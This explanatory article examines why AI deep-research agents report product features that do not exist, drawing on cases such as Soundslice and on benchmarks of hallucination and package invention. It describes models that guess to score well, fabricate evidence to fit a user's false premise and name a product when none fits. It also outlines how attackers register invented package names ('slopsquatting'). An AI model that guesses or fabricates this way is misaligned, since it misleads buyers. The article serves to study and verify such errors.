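# Fabricated and unimplemented product features in AI deep-research reports, and how to verify them

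## What deep-research reports are, and what it means for a feature to exist

A deep-research report is a long report with citations that an AI agent writes after many rounds of searching and reading. A user might ask which of three password managers would suit a company of fifty people, and some minutes later receive several pages with links to sources. The format became widely known in February 2025, when OpenAI added a "deep research" mode to ChatGPT's US$200-a-month plan. According to the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025), OpenAI warned at the time that the tool could sometimes "hallucinate facts", or present invented things as true.

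People use these reports to choose between products. If a report lists a feature that a product lacks, a buyer may choose the wrong product and notice only after paying for it and moving their data. A feature can also "exist" in a limited sense: as a promise, as a button that does nothing, or only for customers on another price plan.

### How a research agent works

A research agent writes such a report. The agent is a language model, the kind of AI that also runs chatbots, with tools such as a search engine and a page reader. Its basic steps are to plan, search, read and write.

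The agent first plans its research by breaking the question into smaller ones. ChatGPT users can see and change this plan before the research begins, and can interrupt later to adjust the focus or the sources (OpenAI, *Deep research in ChatGPT*). Google also lets developers review and change the plan, but its agent starts work at once unless they ask to see one (*Gemini Deep Research agent*).

Searching and reading are separate actions. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent to three moves: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list in which each entry has only a title, a web address and a short snippet. To see the page itself, the agent has to fetch it. It alternates between the two until it decides to stop, and by then it has built up a pool of evidence, D. It then writes the report r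 in answer to the question q, which Yu and colleagues put as

$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D}),$$

where f is the language model and θ stands for the numbers that training fixed inside it. The θ matters here. Those numbers carry whatever the model absorbed in training, so a sentence in the report can come from the pages in D or from the model's memory, and the finished prose need not show which. Yu and colleagues list the filling of gaps from memory among the typical errors of research agents.

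In practice the steps form a loop, because what the agent reads changes what it looks for next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, finds that systems increasingly converge on this design.

As of late 2026, most large AI companies offer a deep-research mode. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) covers those in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and Anthropic's Claude, where it is called "Research" and requires a paid plan. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends Research for questions that need five or more tool calls. In April 2026, Google added two versions for developers, one built for speed and one for thoroughness. The French company Mistral also has a Deep Research mode, and *SearchArt* (2026) counts the Chinese Kimi-Researcher among the prominent commercial systems.

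### Using the reports to choose products

OpenAI promotes deep research for comparing products. Its training page *Deep research* (2025), last updated in September 2026, includes an example that compares the top three password managers for large companies and a general template for comparing two vendors. The template asks for a scorecard and a list of checks to run in a trial. OpenAI then advises the user to plan "what we must test to confirm claims". OpenAI therefore treats the feature claims in these reports as still needing confirmation, and a buyer who copies the scorecard into a purchase proposal without running the trial has skipped that step.

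Advice from a seller does not show what users actually ask for. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, provides somewhat better evidence. Experts developed its 203 research tasks from requests that hired crowd workers had written about everyday life and work. One of its seven subject areas is technical tools and developer resources, and another is company and competitor research. Because the workers wrote for pay, the mix only approximates real demand.

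Wang and colleagues ran twelve agents on the tasks in August 2026. Experts wrote about twenty requirements for each task and weighted them by importance, and the score is the weighted share that the report met. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4% overall, 65.6% on technical tools and 62.9% on company research. A report that leaves out a price loses the same points as one that gets the price wrong, so the scores don't measure the share of statements that were true. They do show that even a strong agent leaves out or gets wrong a good part of what an expert would want in a comparison of tools.

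Relying on the model's memory alone would be far worse. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), a test of how well AI systems choose consumer products, models without web tools found only 1% to 3% of the products they should have found. Tools helped, but every model tested still performed well below human experts.

### The Soundslice case

The best-known false feature in this field came from ordinary chatbot conversations. Soundslice is a web service that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back, edit and practise. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, watches the error logs to see which images the scanner handles badly. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) recounts that an odd kind of upload began to appear in the logs in the first half of 2025: screenshots of ChatGPT sessions. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which uses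 keyboard characters to write guitar music, with rows of hyphens for the strings and numbers for the frets.

Soundslice had never supported this notation, and Holovaty was puzzled for weeks. Then he tried ChatGPT himself, and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. New users had been following the same instructions, and when the import failed, Soundslice looked bad. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* adds that the service had never advertised the feature either.

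Holovaty's team considered putting disclaimers all over the product, but instead built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in the scanner to tell people about it. Holovaty was glad to add something useful but uneasy that misinformation had forced the company to build it.

This case is unusually clear because the person who investigated it knew the whole product and its history, so he could state with certainty that the feature had never existed. An outside buyer can seldom do that. It is also clear because the product later changed, so ChatGPT's instructions, which were false in the spring, became roughly correct once the importer was running.

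A similar case shows how hard it can be to say where a false feature began. OpenCage sells a geocoding service, which converts addresses into map coordinates and back. ChatGPT recommended it for locating a mobile phone from its number and supplied Python code for doing so. *Don't believe ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes OpenCage's reply that it had never offered this feature and technically could not. The Decoder reported that within two months the referrals had grown into a steady flow of users, many of whom tried the service briefly and left. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, OpenCage (2022) had already published a denial of the same feature, so the model may have picked up an existing belief rather than made the feature up.

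### Errors in actual deep-research reports

Few published cases tie a false product feature to a deep-research report, and most documented errors in such reports concern other kinds of fact. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans examined a sample report about smartphones from OpenAI's product page. The report gave Apple's iOS 69% of the Japanese market and Android 31%, citing the data services Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter had not shown 69% in over a year, and the figures behind Statista's page were close to the reverse, 63% for Android and 36% for iOS. In October 2026, TWiT.tv reviewer Mikah Sargent asked several systems about installing a heat pump in Sacramento. ChatGPT's deep-research mode got the tax credit wrong, while its ordinary web search got it right. This was a single question, but it shows that a longer research process does not guarantee a correct answer.

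The closest match to a fabricated feature is a false alarm, because the feature is real. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) collected about a thousand reports and had language models analyze what had gone wrong in each. The paper includes an analysis by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of a report on Obsidian, a note-taking program, written by the open-source agent AFM. The agent had described "Obsidian Bases" as an official plugin for databases. Gemini listed this under "Fabricated Software", stated that no such plugin existed, and claimed that the agent had blended users' wishes for a database into an invented product.

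The Bases plugin is real. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) lists its early beta on 21 May 2025 and its public release on 18 August, four months before the OPPO paper appeared. Gemini also dismissed two events that the agent had dated to July 2025 as "entirely false future events", which suggests that it was relying on training data that ended before that summer. The changelog doesn't show whether those two events took place, but the agent was right about Bases. A buyer who trusted Gemini's check would have wrongly concluded that the feature didn't exist.

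### The states a feature can be in

Part of the trouble is that "the product has this feature" can describe several different situations. The table lists the main ones.

| State | What a customer finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never planned | No working feature and no promise of one | ASCII tablature import in Soundslice before 2025 |
| Announced | A promise or roadmap entry, with nothing to use yet | The programming interface for Obsidian Bases in May 2025 |
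| Stubbed | A button or command that accepts a request, and may report success, without doing the work | An invented case: an "export" command that replies "done" and writes no file |
| Partly working | A feature that handles some uses and not others | Bases in its first beta, with table views only |
| Limited | A working feature, but only in some versions, price plans, platforms or countries | Claude's Research mode, on paid plans only |
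| Released | A working feature in the current public version | Bases from 18 August 2025 |
| Removed | A feature that older versions had | The "Use dark mode" command in Obsidian, which the company dropped in October 2025 |

The states can overlap, and a feature can pass through several of them quickly. In May 2025, Obsidian's list of planned features included a programming interface for its Bases plugin, which would let other software work with the plugin. Obsidian released the first version on 1 October. A report that said Bases had this interface would have been wrong in September but correct in October.

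A feature can be available to some customers and not to others on the same day. Mistral is gradually removing the Chat tab that contains its Deep Research mode, but some large customers may keep it during a six-month changeover, according to Mistral's *Deep Research*. A usable claim about a feature therefore needs a version, a plan and a date, which many claims in reports omit.

### Three kinds of false feature

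With these states in hand, it is possible to separate three ways in which a report can be wrong about a product.

A **fabricated feature** is one that the product lacks and that no source the agent read describes. For example, if an agent had written in early 2025 that Soundslice imports ASCII tablature, without having read this in any source, the feature would have been fabricated. Language models can produce such statements because descriptions of plausible features look much like descriptions of real ones.

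An **unimplemented feature** is described in the product's own pages but does not work in the released product. The invented export command from the table is an example, if the manual presents it as working. So is an announced feature that a report lists as available. In these cases the agent may have copied its source faithfully. Some real projects contain stubs that their documentation describes as finished.

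A **misdescribed feature** exists, but in a different version, price plan, platform or scope from the one the report describes. For example, a report that lists Claude's Research mode as available on the free plan misdescribes it. Recommending a program for a feature that its developers have since removed is also a misdescription, because the feature exists only in an older version.

These definitions do not cover the case where an agent repeats a third party's false tutorial, because a source describes the feature but the product's maker never did. They also concern the product, not the quality of the citation. An unsupported claim, one that the agent's evidence does not back, may still be true.

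The distinction matters in practice because each kind can be recognized by different evidence. A fabricated feature has no citation, or one that leads to a page about something else, and neither the manual nor the release notes mention the feature. Following the citation and searching the documentation will usually expose the fabrication, provided the search is up to date. The mistake over Bases came from confidently saying the feature didn't exist without doing an up-to-date search.

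An unimplemented feature passes that check because the citation is sound and the manual agrees with the report, so somebody has to read the code or run the product to find the fault. Even a trial run can miss a misdescribed feature if the tester uses the expensive plan and the buyer intends to pay for the cheap one. To catch that error, somebody has to compare the version, plan and platform the claim is based on with those the buyer will have.

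## How a language model comes to state a feature that does not exist

A fabricated feature appears in none of the sources the agent read, so the language model that wrote the report must have made it up. Models do this partly because of how developers train and grade them and partly because of how users word their questions. These causes all precede the agent's first search.

### Likely text and rare facts

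A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when its developers have it predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining rewards resemblance to that text. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "To share your calendar, open Settings and" in a description of a little-known scheduling program. Most scheduling programs can share calendars, and most help pages that use this wording go on to name a button. The model is therefore likely to name a button too, even if this program cannot share calendars. Tablature import is a natural feature for a music-notation service, which may be why ChatGPT said Soundslice had it.

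In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The model wrote "Pickleball" and added a short description of the game. It had no information about any Michael Batkin, but sentences that begin like this usually end with a sport.

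Models seldom make this kind of mistake about a country's capital. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the difference with a mathematical argument that holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then use the model as a judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The judge faces a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. If err_iiv is the share that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the share of false statements in the model's own writing, then

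$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small.

Both kinds of misjudgment lead to false output. If the judge accepts an error, the model will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability, and the missing probability goes to other rejected statements. When errors greatly outnumber truths, nearly all of those statements are false.

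Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. After pretraining, the share of these facts that a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appeared only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Some product details are like birthdays, in that a model cannot work them out from other facts. The name of a menu entry, or the version that introduced a setting, may appear on only one page of release notes, and a model that has not learned it from that page has no way to infer it. The question of whether a program has a feature at all has only one wrong answer, which makes the subtracted term |V|/|E| so large that the formula no longer guarantees any errors. Patterns also help the model with this question. If nearly all scheduling programs let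 users share calendars, "yes" is usually right. But a model that follows this pattern will be wrong about a program that lacks the feature, and the error will not look odd to a reader who knows similar products.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to answer questions helpfully and to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against the second aim. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero.

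A penalty for errors changes the best choice. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1+L). The table works this out for four penalties.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
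| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give a little credit. The LifeSearch benchmark for deep research has a similar weakness, since it penalizes errors no more than omissions.

Scoring a model only on accuracy can hide a large difference in error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracted a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

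A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tests a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

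The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question so that the model could take the penalty for errors into account. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But under the rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know".

Models remain overconfident even when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. It is less certain how much of this overconfidence comes from benchmarks, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring schemes and compare the results. They infer that benchmarks contribute to it because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. But accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when a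 model uses a search engine and finds nothing conclusive.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Training a model to decline partly works. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the ordinary chat format, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers then traced the computation behind this reply.

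The researchers build a more readable copy of part of the model from 30 million units, many of which become active for a recognizable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. (They call these units "features", but the term has nothing to do with product features.) They use the copy to form hypotheses about which units influence which others, then test them by strengthening or weakening those units in the original model and observing how its answer changes.

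In a chat, a group of "can't answer" units appears to be active by default and pushes the model towards an apology. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, other units, which respond to familiar names and to questions with known answers, suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" units for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them for the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

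The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" units were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers weakened these units substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it had no reliable information.

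As with Karpathy, a model may recognize a popular product's name without having learned the detail it is asked about. Its training data may mention a note-taking program thousands of times without ever stating whether it exports to a certain file format. If the same mechanism applies to products, which Lindsey and colleagues did not test, fabricated features should be most common where the name is familiar and the detail is rare. OpenAI makes a related point that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

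The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but incomplete. The interventions had to be strong to produce interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" units was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from those successes. The mechanism does not seem unique to Claude, though. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding units in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and showed by intervening on them that they affect the model's behavior.

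### Questions that take the feature for granted

The question "How do I turn on calendar sharing?" presupposes that the program can share calendars. A model that begins its answer with "Open Settings" has accepted this without checking it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured how often models go along with false assumptions of this kind. The study turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests of increasing force. For the calendar example, the mildest would be "Can this program share calendars?" and the strongest would be a demand for an article, with citations, about how well its calendar sharing works.

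The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at different settings for reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Another language model graded the responses and agreed closely with human graders on a sample of about 400. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. These figures include noncommittal answers, so they overstate how often the models endorsed a falsehood. Reasoning modestly raised overall accuracy but made the answers more decisive, including the wrong ones.

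The two strongest levels, which ask for writing that supports the claim, resemble some requests for deep-research reports. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. The model invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always at those two levels, and selected or misrepresented facts to fit the claim in 43%. A buyer who asks "Write a report on how this program's calendar sharing would help our team" therefore takes a greater risk than one who asks whether the program can share calendars and what the evidence is.

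A user might first ask the model whether the question's premise is sound, but this works poorly with small models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this check on five small open models, using real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The fifth scored 0.43 because it accepted nearly every question as sound. The paper also found that signals inside the models separated the sound questions from the unsound ones better than anything the models wrote, so some information about the false premise was present in the model but did not reach the answer.

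### Invented software packages

The best measurements of how often language models invent things come from programming. Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry either contains a name or does not, so researchers can count invented package names by the hundred thousand.

In a study presented in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist, according to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. Getting the same answer again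 from the same model is therefore weak confirmation, and a safeguard that looks for disagreement between two answers would miss many invented names.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer ones in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed among these models. But the lowest rate of invented packages had hardly changed from the 3.6% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in the earlier study. Churilov tested the models without search tools, and all five had stronger successors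 by December 2026, so current agents may do better.

Small models that people run on their own computers still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and on average 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the researchers gave the models retrieved information. A small Qwen model did worst, inventing 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended.

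*WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise found fewer inventions in newer models than in chats that mostly used GPT-3.5, and found that the newer models tended to invent one-off names instead of repeating the same ones. In Churilov's data, most invented names were also one-offs, but a few were very common. Only 104 of the 2,282 invented names came from all five models, but those 104 made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names.

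Some common invented package names show how a likely continuation can be false. Ember, a framework for building websites, includes modules such as "@ember/service" in its main package. Many other JavaScript projects offer modules with similar names for separate installation, and Churilov suggests that models extend this pattern to Ember, presenting its modules as separate packages. If several models learned the same pattern from similar data, checking one model's answer with another gives a buyer less assurance than it seems to.

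These counts also depend on a reliable list of what exists. Churilov's earlier versions reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted correct code as an error. Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another, and the old check treated the second name as an invention. In the study of eight small models, leaving Python's built-in modules off the list would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%. Gemini made the same kind of mistake when it raised a false alarm over Obsidian Bases.

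The rates at which models invent software packages are only a rough guide to how often they fabricate product features, because an invented package is more like an invented product than a false detail about a real one. Invented functions in real libraries and invented parameters, the options that a function accepts, are closer equivalents. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts both as hallucinations, along with libraries that do not exist.

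The rates may also understate the problem for products with little public documentation. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM), software engineering researcher Michael Pradel points out that models invent much more about companies' private code, which they never saw in training. Models have a similar difficulty with business software whose manual is open only to customers.

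### How attackers use invented names

A package name that a model invented can become real if someone registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) explains that a command to install a nonexistent package normally produces an error. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Spracklen and colleagues described the attack for USENIX, a computing association. An attacker asks a model for code, notes a package name that the model invented, and publishes malicious software under that name. When another user asks a similar question, the model may suggest the same name, and the install command then installs the malicious software. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

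*Importing Phantoms* (2025) illustrates the danger with an invented package called "securehashlib". An attacker could publish a real package under that name that scrambles passwords for safe storage, as its name implies, but also secretly sends them to the attacker. A programmer who tested only whether the package worked would find nothing wrong.

Such registrations seem rare so far. Churilov checked the registries in November 2026 and found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, in roughly six months. At least one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, and some may be harmless, since researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.

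### Claims about commercial products

The largest count of AI claims about companies and their products comes from Profound, which sells FactCheck, a tool that alerts companies to false statements AI systems make about them. In August 2026, Profound's *Where do inaccurate AI claims come from?* analyzed more than 158,000 claims from FactCheck and found that between 4.3% and 6.8% were inaccurate, depending on the AI system. Profound has a commercial interest in the problem, and the claims concern the brands in its own data, so the figures may not apply to products in general.

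Pricing and billing made up 12% of the claims but 24% of the inaccurate ones, so their error rate was about twice the average. Profound suggests this is because prices change often and old ones remain on other websites, but says that prices may also be easier for its tool to check. Many of the claims cited web pages, so the errors include claims taken from outdated sources as well as ones the model invented. Profound gives no separate error rate for product features.

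The analysis also appears to treat each company's own records as the truth, so a claim that repeats a company's description of a feature would count as accurate even if the feature did not work.

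## How errors enter while the agent plans, searches and writes

Web search helps a model with facts it never learned, but many errors remain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test built on 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but still hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. A research agent searches and reads many times before it writes, and an error can enter at each step.

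### One false claim, several routes

Timbrel is an invented scheduling program. The standard edition costs $8 per user a month and can send appointments to Outlook but can't bring changes back. A separate edition, Timbrel Teams, costs $18 and syncs both ways. The company promises on its roadmap that the standard edition will get two-way sync next spring. A clinic asks a research agent for a program that syncs both ways with Outlook and costs less than $10 per user.

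The agent may search for "scheduling programs with Outlook sync" and leave out "both ways", so standard Timbrel seems to qualify. If Timbrel's help page fails to load, the agent has only a search snippet that mentions Outlook, and the model may fill in the rest from what such programs usually do. If a review covers both editions, the agent may credit the cheap one with a feature of the expensive one. When it writes, the agent may change "planned for spring" to "supports". Once its notes contain "Timbrel supports two-way sync", it is likely to search for how to set up the sync without ever checking whether it exists.

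Any of these errors can produce the same sentence, "Timbrel syncs both ways with Outlook for $8 a month", so a reader cannot tell from the report which one occurred.

An agent can also make errors after opening the right page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that said a British competition investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024. The government page the report cited gives the date as 3 November. In the reports tested, 10% to 20% of claims had citations that did not support them.

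### How DeepHalluBench traces errors

To find where an error entered, researchers have to examine the agent's steps as well as its report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for six agents, five of them commercial (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok) and one open-source (from Salesforce). Its test, DeepHalluBench, sorts errors into four types.

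| Type of error | What goes wrong | In the Timbrel example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The plan ignores a condition in the question or pursues something else | The agent never looks for two-way sync |
| Grounding | The retrieved evidence does not support a claim, or the claim cites the wrong page | The agent states that the sync works both ways after the help page failed to load |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence and leaves it unused | The agent opens a price table that separates the two editions and ignores it |
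| Propagation | A later step builds on an earlier unsupported claim | The agent looks up the setup steps for a sync that it has wrongly assumed |

Commercial agents do not provide full logs, so the researchers reconstructed each agent's steps from what its web page displayed. They then used a language model to split the plans into single actions, and the working notes and final report into single claims. They told the model to leave out hedged statements, such as those containing "may" or "likely", so the error rates cover only what the agents stated outright.

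An automatic checker then looked for support for each claim in two rounds. In the first, it compared claims in the report with the pages cited for them, and claims in the notes with everything the agent had retrieved. It split the pages into passages of 15 sentences and selected up to five that seemed most relevant. A small specialized model checked whether any of these passages supported the claim. If its confidence that one did was 99% or lower, a larger language model decided.

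The second round dealt with the claims that had failed. For a report claim with a citation, the checker widened its search to all the retrieved pages. If another page supported the claim, the error was a misattribution, and if none did, it was a fabrication. A claim from the notes could still pass if it followed from earlier claims that the checker had accepted. The rate of grounding errors is then

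$$\mathcal{H}_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|},$$

where each C is a set of claims and the bars give the number of claims in it.

The checker's verdicts matched human labels for 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a standard collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, and for 87.3% in a collection of scientific claims. Two specialists also reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 research runs by hand. At first they found discrepancies in 71% of the items. After three rounds of corrections, about 4% remained, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same 20 runs they had used to make the corrections, so the rate on new runs may be higher.

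### What the six agents got wrong

Zhan and colleagues chose their 100 questions to provoke errors. They ran two other open-source agents on 322 candidate questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 75 that the agents handled worst, 25 from each benchmark. They also added 25 questions that have no answer. Error rates on ordinary questions are therefore probably lower than in this study.

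| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Conditions neglected | Planned steps built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

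The first two columns add up to 22% or 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen. OpenAI's agent made more claims with no support anywhere, while Perplexity's more often cited the wrong page. A buyer can find the correct page for a misattributed claim in the agent's own material, but has to search from scratch when a claim is fabricated.

Only 0.4% to 3.9% of the steps the agents planned went against the question. They much more often left out a condition, as when an agent searching for full-time jobs ignored "full-time". OpenAI's agent neglected about one condition in 24, and Salesforce's more than one in four. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also lists "transient constraints" and "objective drift" among the recurring failures of long research runs. Product questions tend to have many conditions, such as a price limit, an operating system and a number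 of users, and a product that fails one of them may be useless to the person asking.

Candidate questions about science and technology caused relatively few errors, while three quarters of those about geography and the environment made it into the final test. Zhan and colleagues suggest that niche subjects are harder. Questions about popular software may therefore cause fewer errors than average, and questions about an obscure program may cause more.

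### When no product fits

The researchers made questions unanswerable by changing one detail in questions that had answers. For example, one original question asked for a footballer who met several conditions, including being born under Taurus. The researchers changed Taurus to Scorpio, and no such player exists. Each agent tried every question twice, and one correct response was enough to get credit.

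| Agent | Answerable questions answered correctly, out of 25 | Unanswerable questions rejected, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 |

Gemini's agent rejected none of the 25 unanswerable questions. It reported finding no answer to seven questions, but all seven had one. The high scores of Qwen and Salesforce in the last column mean little, because neither agent answered any answerable question correctly, and an agent that always gave up would score 25.

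A buyer can easily ask an unanswerable question without knowing it. If no scheduling program under $10 syncs both ways with Outlook, the agent should tell the clinic so. An agent that behaves as Gemini's did in this test would name a program anyway, and it would have to claim a feature or price that the program doesn't have. The agents tested date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at reporting that nothing fits.

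### Unsupported claims can be true

DeepHalluBench calls a claim "fabricated" if the recorded evidence does not support it. Such a claim can still be true, whereas a fabricated feature does not exist. The model may have learned the claim in training, or the agent may have read it on a page that the agent's web interface did not display. A claim can be supported or unsupported, and either true or false, which gives four combinations.

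| | The agent's evidence backs the claim | The agent's evidence does not back it |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature works** | A sound claim | A true but unsupported claim, perhaps from the model's memory |
| **The feature does not work** | An error copied from a source, such as a manual that describes an unimplemented feature | A fabricated feature |

The share of claims that lack backing can be much larger than the share that are false. *AgenticFinBench* (November 2026), a test of financial agents, first looks for backing for each claim in the record of what the agent retrieved, then checks the claim against outside sources where that record is insufficient or contradictory. Of the claims flagged as lacking backing, between 43% and 91% turned out to be true. Those figures come from finance and may not carry over to DeepHalluBench, but they are reason enough not to read its 10% to 15% as a share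 of false statements.

*AgenticFinBench* also counts a claim as grounded when the agent repeats an error from a source, so its hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the sources were right.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 cases in which a checker had rejected a claim as contradicting European heart guidelines. Of these, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. In 235 cases, the claim actually agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and the remaining 37 reflected differences between versions of the guidelines. Version differences are likely to be a frequent problem in checking product claims, because manuals change with every release.

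### How an early error spreads

Some errors lead to others. Once the agent has wrongly noted that Timbrel syncs both ways, it may compare Timbrel's sync with that of other programs, look up its speed and recommend it in the summary, all on the basis of that note.

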